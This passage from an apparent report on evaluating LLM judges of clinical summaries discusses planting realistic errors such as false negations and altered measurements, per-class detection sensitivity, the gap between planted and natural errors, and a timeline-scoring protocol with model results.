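
### Planting realistic errors

To measure a judge's sensitivity, a tester needs summaries with known errors. Natural errors are rare and take a long time to find, so researchers often plant them. A planted error should look like something a model would write, and ReXErr uses rules developed with radiologists to make its errors realistic in this way.

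Their method has GPT-4o change a finding from present to absent. GPT-4o may not simply insert "not", and it must remove details that make no sense once the finding is gone, such as its severity and location. If a report notes surgical clips over the left lung, the false version should be "No clips seen", because a radiologist would not give a location for absent clips. GPT-4o must also replace the original sentence, since adding a denial beside it would make the report contradict itself.

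GPT-4o may change a measurement's value or its unit, but not both. For example, a tube's distance above a landmark in the airway can change from 4.9 cm to 5.8 cm or 4.9 mm. A clinician who reviewed 100 of the altered reports judged 83 plausible.

Some of the planted errors are still too easy to find. In one report, GPT-4o changed a tube's distance from 4.3 cm to 4.3 mm in the findings but left 4.3 cm in the conclusion, so a judge could notice the mismatch without seeing the original. Fox's group also had trouble with repeated facts. They tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, but only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

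These rules would need some additions to test summaries. ReXErr's false negations only change findings from present to absent, but the lost "denies" in Mrs. Hale's summary did the reverse. ReXErr also has no category for the order of events or for who said something. To test for those errors, a tester could write minimal pairs like those in the table of test items.

### Results for each class

A check's overall score can hide a type of error that the check cannot detect. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) tests a very fast check for unusually rare or prominent words on FRANK, a collection of faulty news summaries. The check scored 0.585 overall at separating errors from correct text, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.646 for material from outside the article and 0.562 for wrong entities, but it could not reliably detect wrong pronouns or false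 links between events.

Much of this pattern arises because the check does not use the source article. An invented name may be a rare word, but putting two events in the wrong order does not change the words used. However, the ranking of the classes is not stable. In a second analysis with a different setup, false links scored 0.58 and outside material 0.56. A tester should therefore measure sensitivity for each class with the same judge and settings as the planned test.

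### Whether planted errors are too easy

In *Mycelium*, a review of tests for hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that detectors that succeed on artificial errors may not succeed on natural ones. In Gupta's study, for example, the judges' median detection rate across 11 kinds of planted defect was 95%. But the judges for misplaced text found only 13% of the cases that clinicians had marked themselves, and only 24% of those judges' flags were right. The clinicians often marked problems less clear-cut than one sentence in the wrong section. Similarly, none of the thresholds that Fox's group had set on planted errors worked on real notes from commercial products.

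The correction formula can underestimate the error rate if it uses a sensitivity measured on planted errors. Suppose sensitivity is 0.95 for planted errors but 0.13 for natural ones. With a specificity of 0.95 and a true error rate of 2%, a tester who assumes the 0.95 sensitivity would get a "corrected" rate of about 0.2%.

There is also evidence that training on planted errors can prepare a detector for real ones. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted false claims in scientific peer reviews and trained a detector on them. Experts then found 20 natural errors in 1,161 real reviews, and the detector caught all 20. That is encouraging, but a detector that flagged everything would do the same, and catching 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 86%. The experts looked for kinds of error the researchers had already defined, so the result is weak evidence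 of how well the detector would catch other kinds.

Planted errors are most useful for ruling judges out. If a judge misses obvious reversals of the kind being tested, it will probably miss subtler ones too. A judge that finds them still needs to be tested on natural errors, which people can collect by reviewing a random sample of summaries as well as the ones the judge flags.

### A clinical protocol with a separate score for time

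Some published protocols separate types of error. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three commercial AI scribes, sorts failures into 17 subcategories. It also keeps error counts separate from rates per note, because one scribe writes two notes for each consultation and would otherwise seem to make more errors.

Zhang and colleagues' protocol for timelines of hospital stays is closer to the test described here. With two psychiatric clinicians, they defined three scores, each from 1 to 5. The first covers completeness. The second covers meaning, and its definition names negation, quantities and the person an event belongs to. The third covers whether each event has the right date or period. They calibrated an LLM judge against human scores and used it to compare 11 models on 52 discharge summaries. The table shows four of the models.

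| Model | Completeness | Meaning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.98 | 5.00 | 4.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.77 | 4.90 | 3.44 |
| MedGemma 27B | 4.98 | 4.98 | 2.67 |

MedGemma, a model built for medicine, scored almost as high as the best models on completeness and meaning but far lower on handling time. Reporting only its average score of 4.21 would have hidden most of that gap.

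The judge had difficulty with rare errors. When the researchers compared its labels with the clinician-verified labels for Gemini's timelines, agreement was 0.99 on correct events but only 0.67 on errors, which made up 4% of events.

A hospital could adapt this protocol by splitting the score for meaning into separate scores for negation, quantity and attribution. It would also need to count the denials, figures and attributed statements in each record, since a score from 1 to 5 does not show how many of each a model could have gotten wrong.
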